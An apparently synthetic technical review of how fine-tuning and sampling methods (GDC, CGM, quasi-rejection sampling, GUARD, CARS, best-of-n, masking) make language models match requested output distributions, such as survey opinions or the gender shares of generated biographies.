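When choosing among a few answers, a small model can come within a few percentage points of a distribution it has not seen before, as long as the prompt states that distribution. The result is little evidence of whether the model knows what people in a given country think. The last row is more direct evidence, but it combines opinion questions with urn questions, which can be answered by counting the balls. The training also caused a modest but clear drop of 2.1 points in the model's MMLU score.

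### Survey answers that the model has to predict

Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, removed this help by giving Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the question and the options. The model had to produce the distribution of answers in the American population. The questions came from OpinionQA, which contains 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys. One question was what priority the federal government should give to increasing spending for education. About 54% of respondents called it a top priority, 34% called it important but not a top priority, 8% called it a lower priority, and 4% thought it should not be done.

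Since such options form a scale, Jo measured the gap with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance probability must move along the scale to turn one distribution into the other. Putting probability on "important" instead of "top priority" therefore counts less than putting it on "should not be done". Wasserstein distances are not comparable with total variation distances.

Jo fine-tuned the model with cross-entropy on 70% of the questions and held out 15% for testing. Training reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so nearly all of the improvement carried over to new questions. For comparison, Jo adjusted the original model's temperature, which makes its probabilities more or less even without changing their order. The best single temperature gave a distance of 0.17. Choosing the best temperature for each question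 gave 0.11, but that requires knowing the survey results in advance.

The test questions were new but came from the same surveys. Pollsters often ask several versions of a question, such as how high a priority spending on education should be, then the same for other things, so splitting by individual question can put very similar questions in both the training and test sets. Arabi and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping all prompts with the same question wording in the same set. Jo also found that transfer between topics depended on how closely related they were, as politics is to trust in institutions.

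### Short answers in the model's own words

The match was much worse when the model wasn't given a list of options. Jo's other dataset, ProtoQA, comes from *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. For "Besides books, name something people read", 49 people said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. The model had to reproduce such proportions without seeing the answers. Jo fine-tuned it on the probabilities of each token in the survey answers, with extra weight on the first token, and used 10% of the 8,714 questions for training and 80% for testing.

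Jo measured the result in two ways, which give figures with different meanings. The first experiment computed the model's probability for only the answers that survey respondents had given. After fine-tuning, the average total variation distance was 0.45. This figure makes the match look closer than it is, because the calculation ignores everything else the model might say. A model that gives almost no probability to any survey answer scores 0.5, as this model did before fine-tuning.

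The second experiment is closer to playing the game. For each question, the model generated 100 words, and Jo grouped those with similar meanings, such as "umbrella" and "parasol". Jo then computed each group's probability and rescaled the probabilities to sum to 1. After fine-tuning, the mean total variation distance from the survey was 0.60 on training questions and 0.67 on test questions, down from about 0.74 before. On average, about two thirds of the model's probability on a new question would have to move to other answers to match the survey. The survey's limited size explains little of this distance. For the question about reading, a random panel of 100 people would typically be only about 0.05 away from the population it came from.

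In many of the errors, the model failed to produce a single survey answer. This happened on about 30% of the questions before training. Fine-tuning reduced the share to 10% of the training questions and 20% of the test questions.

On *Family Feud*, the improvement was half as large on new questions as on training questions (7 points compared with 14), whereas in the multiple-choice experiment the two improvements were almost equal. A shortage of training questions is unlikely to be the main reason for this difference, since *Family Feud* had about 870 and OpinionQA had 1,050. Multiple-choice prompts supply the possible answers, so the model only has to assign probabilities to them. In *Family Feud*, the model also has to generate the answers, and what it learns about one question's answers is of little use for the next.

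Fine-tuning on *Family Feud* also affected unrelated tasks. The model remained coherent, but Jo reports that it lost its creative abilities and describes such side effects as unpredictable. The training loss had no term penalizing departures from the original model.

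## Why does a gap remain after training?

A fine-tuned model can miss a requested share because the tilt weights define the wrong target, the network cannot represent the right one, the loss is lowest at a different compromise, or the texts that matter rarely appear in training. These causes usually act together, so a final share such as 36.7% women is not enough to tell how much each contributed. The most useful evidence comes from experiments that remove one cause to see whether a gap remains.

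### Errors in the fitted target

The tolerance in the search for λ may explain up to ten percentage points of a miss on a single feature, but Khalifa and colleagues do not report how far their fitted targets were from the specified values.

With several features, the tolerance applies to the sum of the squared errors. If distance is the square root of that sum, the fitted moments can be at most 0.10 from the requested ones. On the same scale, the trained model missed by 0.13 for a request of 50% women, by 0.22 for four profession shares, and by 0.33 for only scientists, half of them women. At least 0.03, 0.12 and 0.23 of these distances, respectively, must come from something other than the tolerance.

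One such cause is chance. The search for λ uses a sample of base-model texts, and Smith and colleagues derive how much the result varies from sample to sample. For a yes/no feature with share m under the base model, an estimate from N texts has a standard error of about 1/√(N·m(1 − m)). A small change in λ moves the share under the fitted target by μ*(1 − μ*) times as much, where μ* is the requested share, so the typical error in the share is

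μ*(1 − μ*) / √(N·m(1 − m)).

For a target of 50%, this gives:

| Share under the base model | Typical error, 1,000 texts | Typical error, 20,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 7.4% (women) | 3.0 points | 0.7 points |
| 1.2% (scientists) | 7.3 points | 1.6 points |

The formula is a large-sample approximation, and with a base share of 1.2%, a sample of 1,000 texts contains only about 12 relevant ones. Chance errors go in both directions, so they probably don't explain why the share of women ended below 50% in all five experiments that requested 50%. But a search that starts at λ = 0 and stops early always errs towards the base model.

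Khalifa's team also tested 17 tasks with only a pointwise constraint. The target in these tasks is the base model restricted to texts that meet the constraint, so the team did not need to estimate λ and the target contained no such errors. Constraint satisfaction still averaged less than 100% when training stopped, so at least part of the gap arises after the target is fixed.

### Choosing each token before the text is complete

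To match the target, the network has to correct the base model's probability for each next token t by the ratio of V after the token to V before it, where V is the expected weight of the finished text. The ratio comes from adding up P(x) over all the texts that begin with the same opening. For an opening h, the sum is a(h)·V(h), where a(h) is the probability that the base model begins with h. Dividing the sum for the longer opening ht by the sum for h gives the target probability of t:

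p(t | h) = a(ht)·V(ht) / ( a(h)·V(h) ) = a(t | h) · V(ht)/V(h).

The product of the corrections over a whole text is exp(λ·φ(x))/Z, which is 6.8 or 0.54 for the balanced biographies. This overall correction is modest, but dividing it correctly among the tokens requires a forecast at every step.

*Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) attributes the difficulty of this forecast to lack of structure in the model and the constraint. Computing even the probability that a text of a given length ends in the word "love" requires summing over every possible text with that ending. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows some 10¹⁸⁸ texts of 40 tokens. If each token were independent of the others, one could read the probability directly from the network, but such a model would write poor text. When the feature is a neural classifier, its score does not break down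 into contributions from single tokens.

These obstacles rule out exact calculation, but a network might still learn a good approximation. A simplified version of one of GDC's tasks shows what it would have to learn. Suppose that every text must contain "amazing", that texts are 40 tokens long, and that the base model seldom writes the word but is equally likely to write it at any position. In the target distribution, the word's first appearance is then equally likely at each of the 40 positions. If the word has not yet appeared, the model should write it next with probability 1/40 at the first token, 1/20 at the 21st, 1/2 at the 39th and 1 at the last. Once the word has appeared, the model should return to the base model's probabilities.

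A network that learned only to write "amazing" with probability 1/40 at every position would include it in 64% of texts. Using a probability of 1/10 until the word appears would raise the share to 98.5%, but about half of the texts would contain it within the first seven tokens, compared with 17.5% under the target. To match the target, the network has to track how much of the text is left. In real text, it also has to favour words that make "amazing" a natural continuation.

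### Training on true samples from the target

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 could learn this task from correct examples. They generated a million texts with GPT-2 and kept the roughly 5,000 that contained "amazing", which took two days of processing. The selected texts are exact samples from the target distribution. They then fine-tuned GPT-2 on these texts with ordinary supervised training, stopping when the loss on held-out texts began to rise.

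The model trained with supervision on exact samples included "amazing" less often than the model trained with GDC. Supervised training lowers the same forward KL divergence as GDC but needs no tilt weights, importance weights or proposal distribution, so errors in these components cannot explain why the supervised model fell short. Khalifa and colleagues concluded that the result raises doubts about GPT-2's ability to learn such an unusual constraint, though they acknowledged that a much larger training set might have produced better statistics.

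The second explanation deserves at least as much weight as the first. Five thousand texts are few for a network with over 100 million parameters, while GDC kept generating new ones throughout training. The stopping rule may have contributed too. Raising the share of texts with the word from 50% to 90% lowers the loss by about 0.6 nats per text, and overfitting to the other words could easily outweigh such a small gain. (The count of 5,000 is also puzzling, since the paper elsewhere gives the frequency of "amazing" as about one text in 1,000, which would yield only 1,000 texts.)

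Later experiments suggest that the network could often have matched the target more closely than it did with GDC. Go and colleagues reached a lower forward KL with the same network by training on a different divergence. In the experiment on children's stories, Smith and colleagues report that GDC removed about 81% of the gender imbalance and CGM-relax removed up to 94%. Both methods fine-tuned the same Gemma model, so the network could have corrected about two thirds of the imbalance that GDC left. This does not show that the network could have matched the whole target distribution, because the comparison covers only the gender shares and CGM-relax also moved further from the base model.

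### Targets that no efficient model can match

Next-token prediction has proven limits for some target distributions. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021) show in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* that some distributions have scores that are easy to compute for complete texts but next-token probabilities that are NP-hard even to approximate. A problem is NP-hard if a fast general method for solving it would also give fast methods for thousands of well-known problems that have none so far.

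In an example simpler than their construction, a base model writes a logical formula and then assigns "true" or "false" to each variable by tossing a coin. A pointwise constraint requires the assignment to make the formula true. For the formula "(A or not B or C) and (A or not D)", 11 of the 16 possible assignments satisfy the constraint, and A is true in eight of these. The target probability of writing "true" for A is therefore 8/11, or 73%.

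Checking a finished assignment is quick, but choosing its first value with the right probability requires knowing how many solutions begin with "true" and how many with "false". With four variables, all the cases can be listed, but with 100 variables there are about 10³⁰. Even determining whether "true" should have a nonzero probability means deciding whether a formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

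More training does not remove this limit. Lin's team allows unlimited data and computation during training, and even an oracle that supplies the best possible parameters. The number of parameters would still have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the text, assuming NP ⊄ P/poly. This common assumption in complexity theory is roughly that precomputed information of moderate size cannot make NP-complete problems quick to solve. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes training an autoregressive model to imitate an energy-based one as distillation and cites the same result as an obstacle. GDC performs this kind of distillation when it trains π to approximate P.

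Each alternative that Lin and colleagues consider has a drawback. Energy-based models such as P score texts quickly but cannot generate them efficiently. Models that write hidden intermediate steps before the visible text can represent harder distributions, but the probability of a visible text is a sum over all the hidden steps that might have produced it. This would be a serious problem for DPG and CGM, which need π(x) for every training text. A lookup table can represent any distribution but is enormous.

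The theorem shows that there are targets that no practical autoregressive model can match, but it concerns the hardest cases as texts grow longer. It doesn't establish whether a network can balance 40-token biographies according to a count of pronouns, and no one has shown that any of GDC's targets contains such a case. In the simplified "amazing" task, the correct probabilities follow from the number of tokens left. Connecting the theorem to the observed misses would therefore be conjecture.

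### Entropy and the range of dependence

Some targets fall between these extremes because a network could represent them but would learn them only with difficulty. In *What's in a Tree?*, Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) measured what makes a distribution hard to reach by fine-tuning, using artificial text with a known distribution. Their generators, called tree-grams, predict each token by combining a limited number of preceding tokens in a hierarchy. One setting controls how many preceding tokens the generator uses, and another how complex a pattern it can represent. The team trained the generators on TinyStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and used them to produce simplified versions of it.

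They then trained small transformers on text from one generator and fine-tuned all their parameters on text from another. Because a generator's probabilities are known, one can compute its entropy rate, the lowest average loss per token that any model could achieve on its text. The fine-tuned model's loss above this minimum is the forward KL divergence per token between the generator and the model. They report it as a fraction of the minimum.

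The gap depended mainly on the target. It grew with the target's entropy rate, so less predictable text was harder to match. At similar entropy, the gap was larger for targets with longer-range dependencies, measured by how slowly the statistical association between tokens faded with distance. The initial training mattered less. Training first on text that was too simple made the result worse, but the initial training made almost no difference when the target was simple.

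A formula estimates the gap from the target's entropy and range of dependence, with a penalty when the initial text carried less information than the target. It explained 82% to 99% of the variation in the gap in each setting and also predicted the gap for targets left out of the fit. Das and colleagues call the formula ad hoc, and the clear relationship with entropy disappears if text simplified by limiting the generator's memory is pooled with text simplified by limiting its complexity.

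This was ordinary next-token training, without features or requested shares, so it is only indirectly relevant to distributional control. Entropy probably doesn't explain the misses on women's biographies. Going from 7.4% to 50% women raises the entropy of the choice between the two groups from 0.26 to 0.69 nats, but that increase is spread over a whole text and is negligible per token. The range of dependence is a better candidate, because a constraint on the complete text makes early tokens depend on what is likely to come later. Testing this would require varying the distance over which a constraint acts while holding the requested share fixed, which none of the experiments on distributional control did.

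### What the penalty weight costs

CGM-relax has a source of error that GDC lacks, since its penalty weight makes even a perfect network stop short of the requested moments. Smith and colleagues give an upper limit on this error that holds for any ρ:

moment error ≤ √( ρ · D(p‖a) ).

For the balanced biographies and ρ = 0.01, the limit is eight percentage points, while the actual error at the optimum is 1.2 points.

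Their proof that the error shrinks in proportion to ρ also shows when a given ρ is small enough. For a single yes/no feature, the loss achieves approximately this fraction of the required tilt weight:

2v / (2v + ρ), where v = μ*(1 − μ*).

With ρ = 0.01, the fraction is 98% for a target of 50% but only 66% for a target of 1%. If a feature occurs in 2% of the base model's texts and the request is to halve it, the optimum is a share of 1.24%. The error is only 0.24 percentage points, but that is about a quarter of the requested reduction. Missing the target for a rare feature adds little to a squared error measured in shares, so the penalty for moving away from the base model outweighs it sooner. Measuring the error relative to the target largely removes this disadvantage.

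### Too few relevant samples

Smith's team also ran simulations in which they knew the right answer. They used a diffusion model, which produces a sample by gradually transforming random noise, and set it up so that its output exactly followed a mixture of two bell curves. When the task was to raise the share of outputs from the right-hand curve from 50% to 80%, both CGM methods were highly accurate with suitable settings.

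For rare events, the target was half the right-hand curve's starting probability, which ranged from 80% to about one in 10,000. The loss measured error relative to the target, so small probabilities did not distort the result. Each update drew only 100 samples.

| Initial probability | Reduction in calibration error | Chance that the first batch contains a rare sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 80–90% | 63% |
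| 1 in 1,000 | about 50% | 10% |
| 1 in 10,000 | smaller still | 1% |

Smith and colleagues found the result at 1 in 1,000 surprisingly good, because most batches contained no example of the event whose frequency the model had to correct. They suspect that larger batches would extend the method to rarer events, but they have not shown this. The reported percentage reductions in error may also overstate the improvement. The paper defines error through a squared loss, and if the percentages refer to the squared quantity, the model at 1 in 1,000 went from twice the requested probability to about 1.7 times it.

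The diffusion model does not generate tokens, so next-token prediction cannot have caused these errors. A gap can arise simply because the relevant outcomes rarely appear in training.

However, training can still reach a target when the event is rare at the start. In a second test, the target was to raise the right-hand curve to 80%, and CGM met it accurately even from an initial probability of 1 in 1,000. This is probably because successful updates make the event more common and so supply more examples for later updates, whereas successful updates toward halving a rare event leave fewer examples. GDC's rare features were all supposed to become more common, and its proposal distribution also improves during training, so the low initial share of scientists probably does not fully explain the large misses on science. Scientific biographies are also much harder to learn than a choice between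 two bell curves.

Imposing many constraints at once causes a different shortage. In another simulation, each of a set of independent features appeared in 50% of the base model's outputs, and the target was 80% for each. CGM-reward performed well with fewer than ten features. With more than 30, it usually could not compute tilt weights, even from 100,000 samples.

No reweighting of the samples can then produce the requested averages. If each of 50 features must appear in 80% of outputs, the reweighted samples must average 40 features each. Under the base model, only about one sample in 84,000 has at least 40, so a set of 100,000 may contain none. The calculation fails sooner than this suggests because the weights have to produce the right share for every feature separately. Smith's team had the same problem with real protein-design models and had to cut the number of constraints from 99 to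 15 before 2,500 samples were enough.

CGM-relax removed most of the error with up to 1,000 constraints. But it moved the model further from the base model than necessary, and the excess grew in proportion to the number of constraints.

Smith's team then gave CGM-reward the exact tilt weights, which eliminated all error in the target, but CGM-relax still did better. With a perfect network and perfect training, CGM-reward would have done better, because only its optimum is the target. CGM-reward must therefore have failed to reach its optimum, but the experiment does not show whether the diffusion model could not represent that optimum or training did not find it.

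## Can the gap be closed when sampling?

### Discarding the surplus

Fine-tuning has to build the target into the network's next-token probabilities, but it is also possible to generate complete texts and discard some of them. For the balanced biographies, this method, called *rejection sampling*, matches the target distribution exactly. It keeps every base-model biography of a woman and a random 8% of the others. Of 1,000 base-model texts, about 74 of each kind remain, an acceptance rate of 15%.

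Rejection sampling draws a text x from a proposal q and accepts it with probability P(x)/(B·q(x)), where the *acceptance bound* B is at least as large as P(x)/q(x) for every text. The probability of drawing and accepting x is q(x) · P(x)/(B·q(x)) = P(x)/B. The proposal cancels out, so the accepted texts follow p whatever q is, and the acceptance rate is Z/B.

The sampler discards fewer texts when the proposal is closer to the target. Suppose a fine-tuned model writes 36.7% biographies of women and has the right relative probabilities within each group. The largest value of P(x)/π(x) is then 2.52. The sampler keeps every biography of a woman and 58% of the others, which gives an acceptance rate of 73%, or 1.4 generated texts per kept text. For this target, the sampler therefore closes the 13-point gap that results from always using the model's first draw.

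For a single yes/no feature, λ is not needed. A program can toss a coin to decide whether the next biography should be about a woman, then draw texts until one matches. Each biography takes an average of 7.3 draws from the base model and 2.2 from the fine-tuned one, and half of the resulting biographies are about women even if the fitted λ was wrong. But if training has changed which biographies of women the model writes, the coin toss does not correct that error.

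### Quasi-rejection sampling

With a neural network as the proposal, nobody knows the largest value of P(x)/q(x), because finding it would mean checking every possible text. Eikema and colleagues therefore proposed *quasi-rejection sampling*, which works with any positive B:

1. Draw a text x from q.
2. Compute r = min(1, P(x)/(B·q(x))).
3. Output x with probability r. Otherwise, return to step 1.

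If B is at least as large as every ratio, this is ordinary rejection sampling. If not, the sampler would need to accept some texts with a probability above 1, which is impossible, so they come out too rarely. The output follows a truncated version of the target,

p_B(x) = min( P(x), B·q(x) ) / Z_B,

where Z_B is the sum of the numerator over all texts. The acceptance rate is Z_B/B, which falls as B rises.

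The total variation distance between p and p_B is at most the total target probability of the texts for which P(x)/q(x) exceeds B. Truncation leaves the score P(x) of every other text unchanged but lowers the total from Z to Z_B, so the probabilities of those other texts cannot decrease. Only texts whose ratio exceeds B can therefore be less likely under p_B than under p. The total variation distance is the sum of these decreases, and no text's probability can decrease by more than its target probability.

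The fine-tuned model in the example, with 36.7% women, gives these results:

| B | Acceptance rate | Women among accepted texts | Total variation distance | Guaranteed limit on the distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.46 | 100% | 36.7% | 0.133 | 0.50 |
| 2.00 | 83% | 44.2% | 0.058 | 0.50 |
| 2.52 | 73% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

The guarantee can be very loose. At B = 2, every biography of a woman is beyond the bound, so the guaranteed limit is 0.50, but the actual distance is 0.058. Eikema and colleagues also estimate the distance directly, using importance sampling. One set of texts from q is enough to estimate the distance and the acceptance rate for every value of B, so a user can choose the trade-off in advance. A variant of the algorithm automatically sets B as high as a chosen minimum acceptance rate allows.

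As B grows, p_B converges to p, provided that q can produce every text that p can, even if the ratio of p to q has no finite bound. Eikema and colleagues demonstrate this by sampling from a Poisson distribution with a mean of 11, using one with a mean of 10 as the proposal. The ratio grows without limit, which rules out ordinary rejection sampling. Quasi-rejection sampling still brought the total variation distance below 0.0001 while accepting a quarter of the draws.

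Convergence can be slow if the proposal gives too little probability to part of the target. If a model again gives a total probability of one in a million to texts that make up 20% of the target, restoring them fully would require an acceptance rate of one in 200,000. Even a million texts sampled from this model have a 37% chance of including none of the missing ones, in which case the sample wouldn't show that such a low rate is needed.

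### Scientists and "Wikileaks"

Eikema and colleagues applied quasi-rejection sampling to one of the hardest requests from the GDC experiments, which was for biographies of scientists only, half of them women. They used the fine-tuned model from those experiments as the proposal and estimated the results from a million of its texts.

| Acceptance rate | Scientists | Women | Total variation distance |
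|---|---|---|---|
| Every text | 69.0% | 27.3% | not stated |
| 1 in 10 | 99.7% | 44.8% | 0.27 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.8% | 49.5% | close to 0 |

Such estimates were checked by generating 50,000 texts at each of several acceptance rates, and the shares in those texts closely matched the estimates. Keeping one of every ten generated texts removed most of the moment error. But the distance of 0.27 is much larger than the remaining error in either share, so the sampler was still producing the wrong mix of biographies at this setting.

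Accepting one in 1,000 of the fine-tuned model's texts nearly eliminates the error, but rejection sampling from the base model would eliminate it entirely while accepting more texts, about one in 360. It would keep all the biographies of female scientists (0.14% of the base model's output) and about 8% of the biographies of other scientists, and discard the rest. The fine-tuned model is therefore useful as a proposal only at higher acceptance rates, where the user tolerates some error.

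Fine-tuning helped more with the requirement that every text contain "Wikileaks". With the fine-tuned model as the proposal, quasi-rejection sampling reached very low total variation distances at higher acceptance rates than the one in 12,500 from filtering GPT-2's own texts. The team also tried five prompts, such as "Wikileaks, Wikileaks, Wikileaks.", to make GPT-2 a better proposal without training. Some prompts worked much better than others, but none worked as well as the fine-tuned model.

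If the proposal distribution is poor, even rejecting nearly all samples may not close the gap. In a paraphrasing test on three sentences, the proposal translated each sentence into German and back. When one in 100,000 samples was accepted, the total variation distance from the target was near zero for one sentence, but 0.20 and 0.42 for the other two.

### Guaranteed generation

For a pointwise constraint, a simpler sampler can draw from the fine-tuned model until a text satisfies the constraint. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, call this combination of fine-tuning and rejection sampling GUARD. They argue that some filtering at sampling time is unavoidable, because fine-tuning alone cannot guarantee that every text complies. They also extend the impossibility result of Lin and colleagues to pointwise constraints.

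Let π_b be the distribution of the texts that pass the filter. Kim and colleagues show that

D(p‖π) = D(p‖π_b) − ln(acceptance rate).

This equation splits the forward KL into a feature part and a within-value part. The filter removes the feature part by discarding texts and leaves the within-value part unchanged. Both terms on the right are nonnegative, so training that lowers D(p‖π) limits both how many texts the sampler discards and the error that remains. Kim and colleagues train with DPG for this reason.

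GUARD was tested on two tasks. In one, Gemma-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, had to write 30-token texts containing the word "amazing". In the other, a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on short stories had to give stories with sad openings a very positive last sentence.

| | Accepted from the base model | Accepted after training | Draws per accepted text, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Amazing" | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435, 2.4 |
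| Positive ending | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200, 3.3 |

In the "amazing" task, the accepted texts were still 0.63 nats from the target. An acceptance rate of 41.6% corresponds to 0.88 nats, so the trained model was about 1.5 nats away before filtering, and the filter removed a little more than half of that distance. Training used 800,000 draws, but each accepted text then took about 430 fewer draws than it would have with the base model. Training therefore reduces the total number of draws after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for the training updates. Filtering the base model is better for a user who needs fewer texts, or texts that follow the target distribution exactly.

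Kim and colleagues also tried prompting the model to use the word "amazing". This raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the accepted texts were far from the target. They resembled one another more and tended to use the word near the beginning, whereas in the target its position was spread fairly evenly. Prompting was more useful for starting DPG, because it supplied texts with the word while the model still rarely wrote it.

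Better samplers can reduce the error left by the filter. Starting from a deliberately poor proposal, Kim and colleagues compared quasi-rejection sampling with independent Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov chain method that repeatedly either keeps the current text or replaces it with a new draw. Quasi-rejection sampling halved the divergence with 1.36 times as many draws as plain filtering, and Metropolis–Hastings did so with ten times as many. Cutting the divergence to a tenth took almost 10 and 50 times as many, respectively. They measured divergence only through the position of "amazing" in the text, so the true divergence may have been larger.

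GUARD handles only yes/no requirements on each text. No single text can fail a request for 50% women, so meeting that request requires the weighted acceptance used in rejection or quasi-rejection sampling.

### Ruling out hopeless openings

Some constraint violations can be detected long before a text is finished. For example, a misplaced bracket makes a database query invalid whatever follows. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) uses this to make exact sampling more efficient. Each time the model generates a text, the paper's algorithm, CARS, checks which next tokens would have made the text invalid at each position. It records these invalid continuations in a tree and removes their probability from all later draws. The remaining texts keep their relative probabilities, so the accepted texts still follow the target distribution exactly, and the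 acceptance rate never falls.

Parys and colleagues tested CARS on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,034 questions that the model had to translate into database queries. Sequential Monte Carlo used ten parallel texts per query. Masking prevents the model from choosing invalid tokens as it writes.

| Method | Texts generated per query | Queries with the correct result |
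|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| CARS | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Sequential Monte Carlo | 10 | 56.7% |
| Masking | 1.00 | 52.5% |

The top three methods differed by no more than the variation between runs, but masking was clearly worse. Sequential Monte Carlo converges to the target as the number of parallel texts grows. With ten parallel texts, its estimated KL divergence was about twice that of CARS.

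Parys and colleagues point out that CARS works poorly when violations appear late, such as when a text must have a particular token at position 20. Each failed text then rules out only a tiny part of the possibilities. On one task, generating test files for database software, no exact method produced 100 valid texts from 2,000 attempts with the Qwen models. The "amazing" constraint causes the same problem, since almost any opening can still lead to the word. A request for 50% women creates no dead ends for CARS to record.

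### Why best-of-n misses the target

*Best-of-n* sampling draws n texts from the base model and returns the one with the highest reward. It requires neither λ nor the texts' probabilities, so it is a tempting substitute for the methods above.

Let F(r) be the probability that one draw has a reward of at most r. For a text with reward r to win, the other n − 1 draws must all score lower, so best-of-n multiplies the text's probability by n·F(r)ⁿ⁻¹. The target distribution multiplies it by exp(λr)/Z instead. The two agree only if

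F(r) = exp( λ(r − b)/(n − 1) ) for r ≤ b,

where b is the highest possible reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when no two draws have the same reward. Rewards would have to be most common just below the maximum and become exponentially rarer further down.

With other reward distributions, best-of-n output can differ from the target even when the average rewards match. If a sentiment score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base model, best-of-4 and a tilt with λ = 4.8 both raise the average score to 0.8. But texts that score below 0.25 make up 1.9% of the tilted target and only 0.4% of the best-of-4 output.

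Balasundaram and Rameshwar also show that the KL divergence per token between the two distributions approaches zero as texts get longer, if n grows exponentially with length. To prove this, they assume that each token depends on a limited number of previous ones and that the reward is a sum over neighbouring parts of the text. The divergence for the whole text can still be large even when the divergence per token is negligible.

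The theorem doesn't cover a yes/no feature, because many texts have the same reward. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it preserves the relative probabilities of texts with the same reward. It then gives 45.9% women with n = 8, 49.9% with n = 9 and 53.6% with n = 10, so best-of-9 happens to be nearly right for the balanced biographies. But with a base model that wrote 40% women, best-of-2 would give 64%, and no value of n would give 50%.

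### Why masking distorts proportions

Masking gives zero probability to every token that would make the constraint impossible to satisfy and rescales the probabilities of the others. Every text it completes is valid, but the texts appear in the wrong proportions.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A model writes five binary digits at random. The constraint allows any string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. There are 17 valid strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the model still starts with 0 half of the time, and the mask then forces it to write four more zeros, so 00000 makes up half of the output.

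Under a pointwise constraint, V(h) is the probability that an opening h will lead to a valid text, which *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) calls the survival probability. Masking checks only whether this probability is above zero after each possible next token. According to *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024), this amplifies improbable texts, because the model commits to an opening even if most of the opening's likely continuations are invalid.

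Kim and colleagues measured a similar distortion in the "amazing" task. They let Gemma-2B write freely and, if the word had not appeared in the first 29 tokens, forced it as the last token. Every text then contained "amazing", but nearly always at the end. The forward KL from the target was 6.06 nats, about the same as for the unmodified base model, because texts with the word in any earlier position were no more probable than before.

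Özgü and colleagues correct masking with a small model that estimates V. This estimator is trained on 1,000 texts per grammar and uses information that the masking software already computes. Averaged over grammars, the correction reduced the KL divergence from the target by a factor of four to five, while sampling took at most 1.25 times as long. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) keeps the beginning of a valid text, has the language model rewrite the rest with masking, and then accepts or rejects the new version. *GrammarRL* (2026) trains the language model with the mask in place, but the training objective is a reward with a KL penalty, which need not reproduce the target's proportions.

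Masking could also produce a misleading balance in the biographies. Suppose a program tossed a coin before each text and, on heads, blocked "he", "his" and "him". The pronoun count would come close to 50% women. But the openings would still come from the base model and mostly introduce men, so many of the "women" would have men's names and careers.

### What an exact sampler leaves uncorrected

An exact sampler reproduces the fitted target, including any error in λ, so if the fitted target has 40% women, the output does too. Eikema and colleagues found that, in some experiments, quasi-rejection sampling matched the target so closely that small errors in λ became visible. These errors are easier to fix in a sampler than in a trained model, because changing λ changes only the acceptance probabilities and requires no retraining.

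Errors in the feature are harder to detect because the sampler accepts every text the classifier labels as correct. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that texts that pass GUARD's filter can still be undesirable. The risk is greatest for rare features. If one text in 1,000 truly has the feature and the classifier wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the others, about half of the accepted texts are errors, even though the classifier labels 100% of them as having the feature.

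The number of draws needed for exact sampling can also rise steeply with the number of constraints. In the simulation with independent features that each had to rise from 50% to 80%, each feature multiplies the largest ratio p(x)/a(x) by 1.6. With 50 features, exact rejection sampling from the base model would take about 16 billion draws per accepted text. Quasi-rejection sampling with a total variation distance of at most 0.02 would still take about 16 million.

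Even at moderate acceptance rates, rejection sampling prevents a chat system from showing users the text as the model writes it, because the sampler can compute a feature of the complete text only once the text is finished.

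## What does a remaining gap do to the preferences a model expresses?

A target distribution can be read as a statement of preference. Suppose the base model is equally likely to write two texts, only one of which is a biography of a woman. A tilt weight of 2.53 for biographies of women means that this text should be 12.5 times as probable as the other. "Preference" here refers only to such relative probabilities, not to anything a model wants. The trained model's outputs express preferences in the same sense, and when training falls short of the target, those preferences can be weaker than the requested ones or differ in kind.

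### A weakened preference

The GDC model that was supposed to write 50% biographies of women wrote 36.7%. Suppose it kept the base model's relative probabilities within each group. Its distribution is then also an exponential tilt of the base model, with a smaller weight, the *realised tilt*:

ln(0.367 / 0.633) − ln(0.074 / 0.926) ≈ 1.98.

This is 78% of the requested 2.53. The same distribution would exactly match a request for 36.7% women. It would also be the optimum for the original request if the KL penalty were 1.28 times as strong. We therefore can't tell from the outputs alone whether training fell short, the request was smaller, or the penalty was stronger.

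With a weakened tilt, the trained model keeps part of the base model's preference. On the log-odds scale, the base model was 2.53 from parity between women and others, and the trained model was 0.55 away, or 22% of the original distance. The result was similar when Khalifa and colleagues requested equal shares of art and science. The base model wrote 7.3 times as many biographies in art as in science, and the trained model wrote 1.6 times as many, so 23% of the preference for art remained on a log scale.

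The realised tilt describes only each group's share of the outputs. A model that reaches 50% women while using only half of its repertoire of biographies has exactly the requested tilt, but its outputs also express a strong, unrequested preference for the biographies it kept.

### Combinations that separate shares hide

When a model is asked to write biographies only of scientists, half of them women, half of the scientists should be women. After training, 74.7% of the biographies were about scientists and 28.8% were about women, so the share of women among the scientists could be anywhere from about 5% to 39%. The upper limit assumes that every biography of a woman was about a scientist, which gives 28.8 / 74.7, or about 39%. The lower limit assumes as little overlap as possible between the two groups. Their shares add up to 103.5%, so at least 3.5% of all the biographies must be about female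 scientists, which gives 3.5 / 74.7, or about 5%.

In general, if s is the share of texts in the profession and w the share about women, the share of women within the profession lies between

max(0, s + w − 1) / s and min(s, w) / s.

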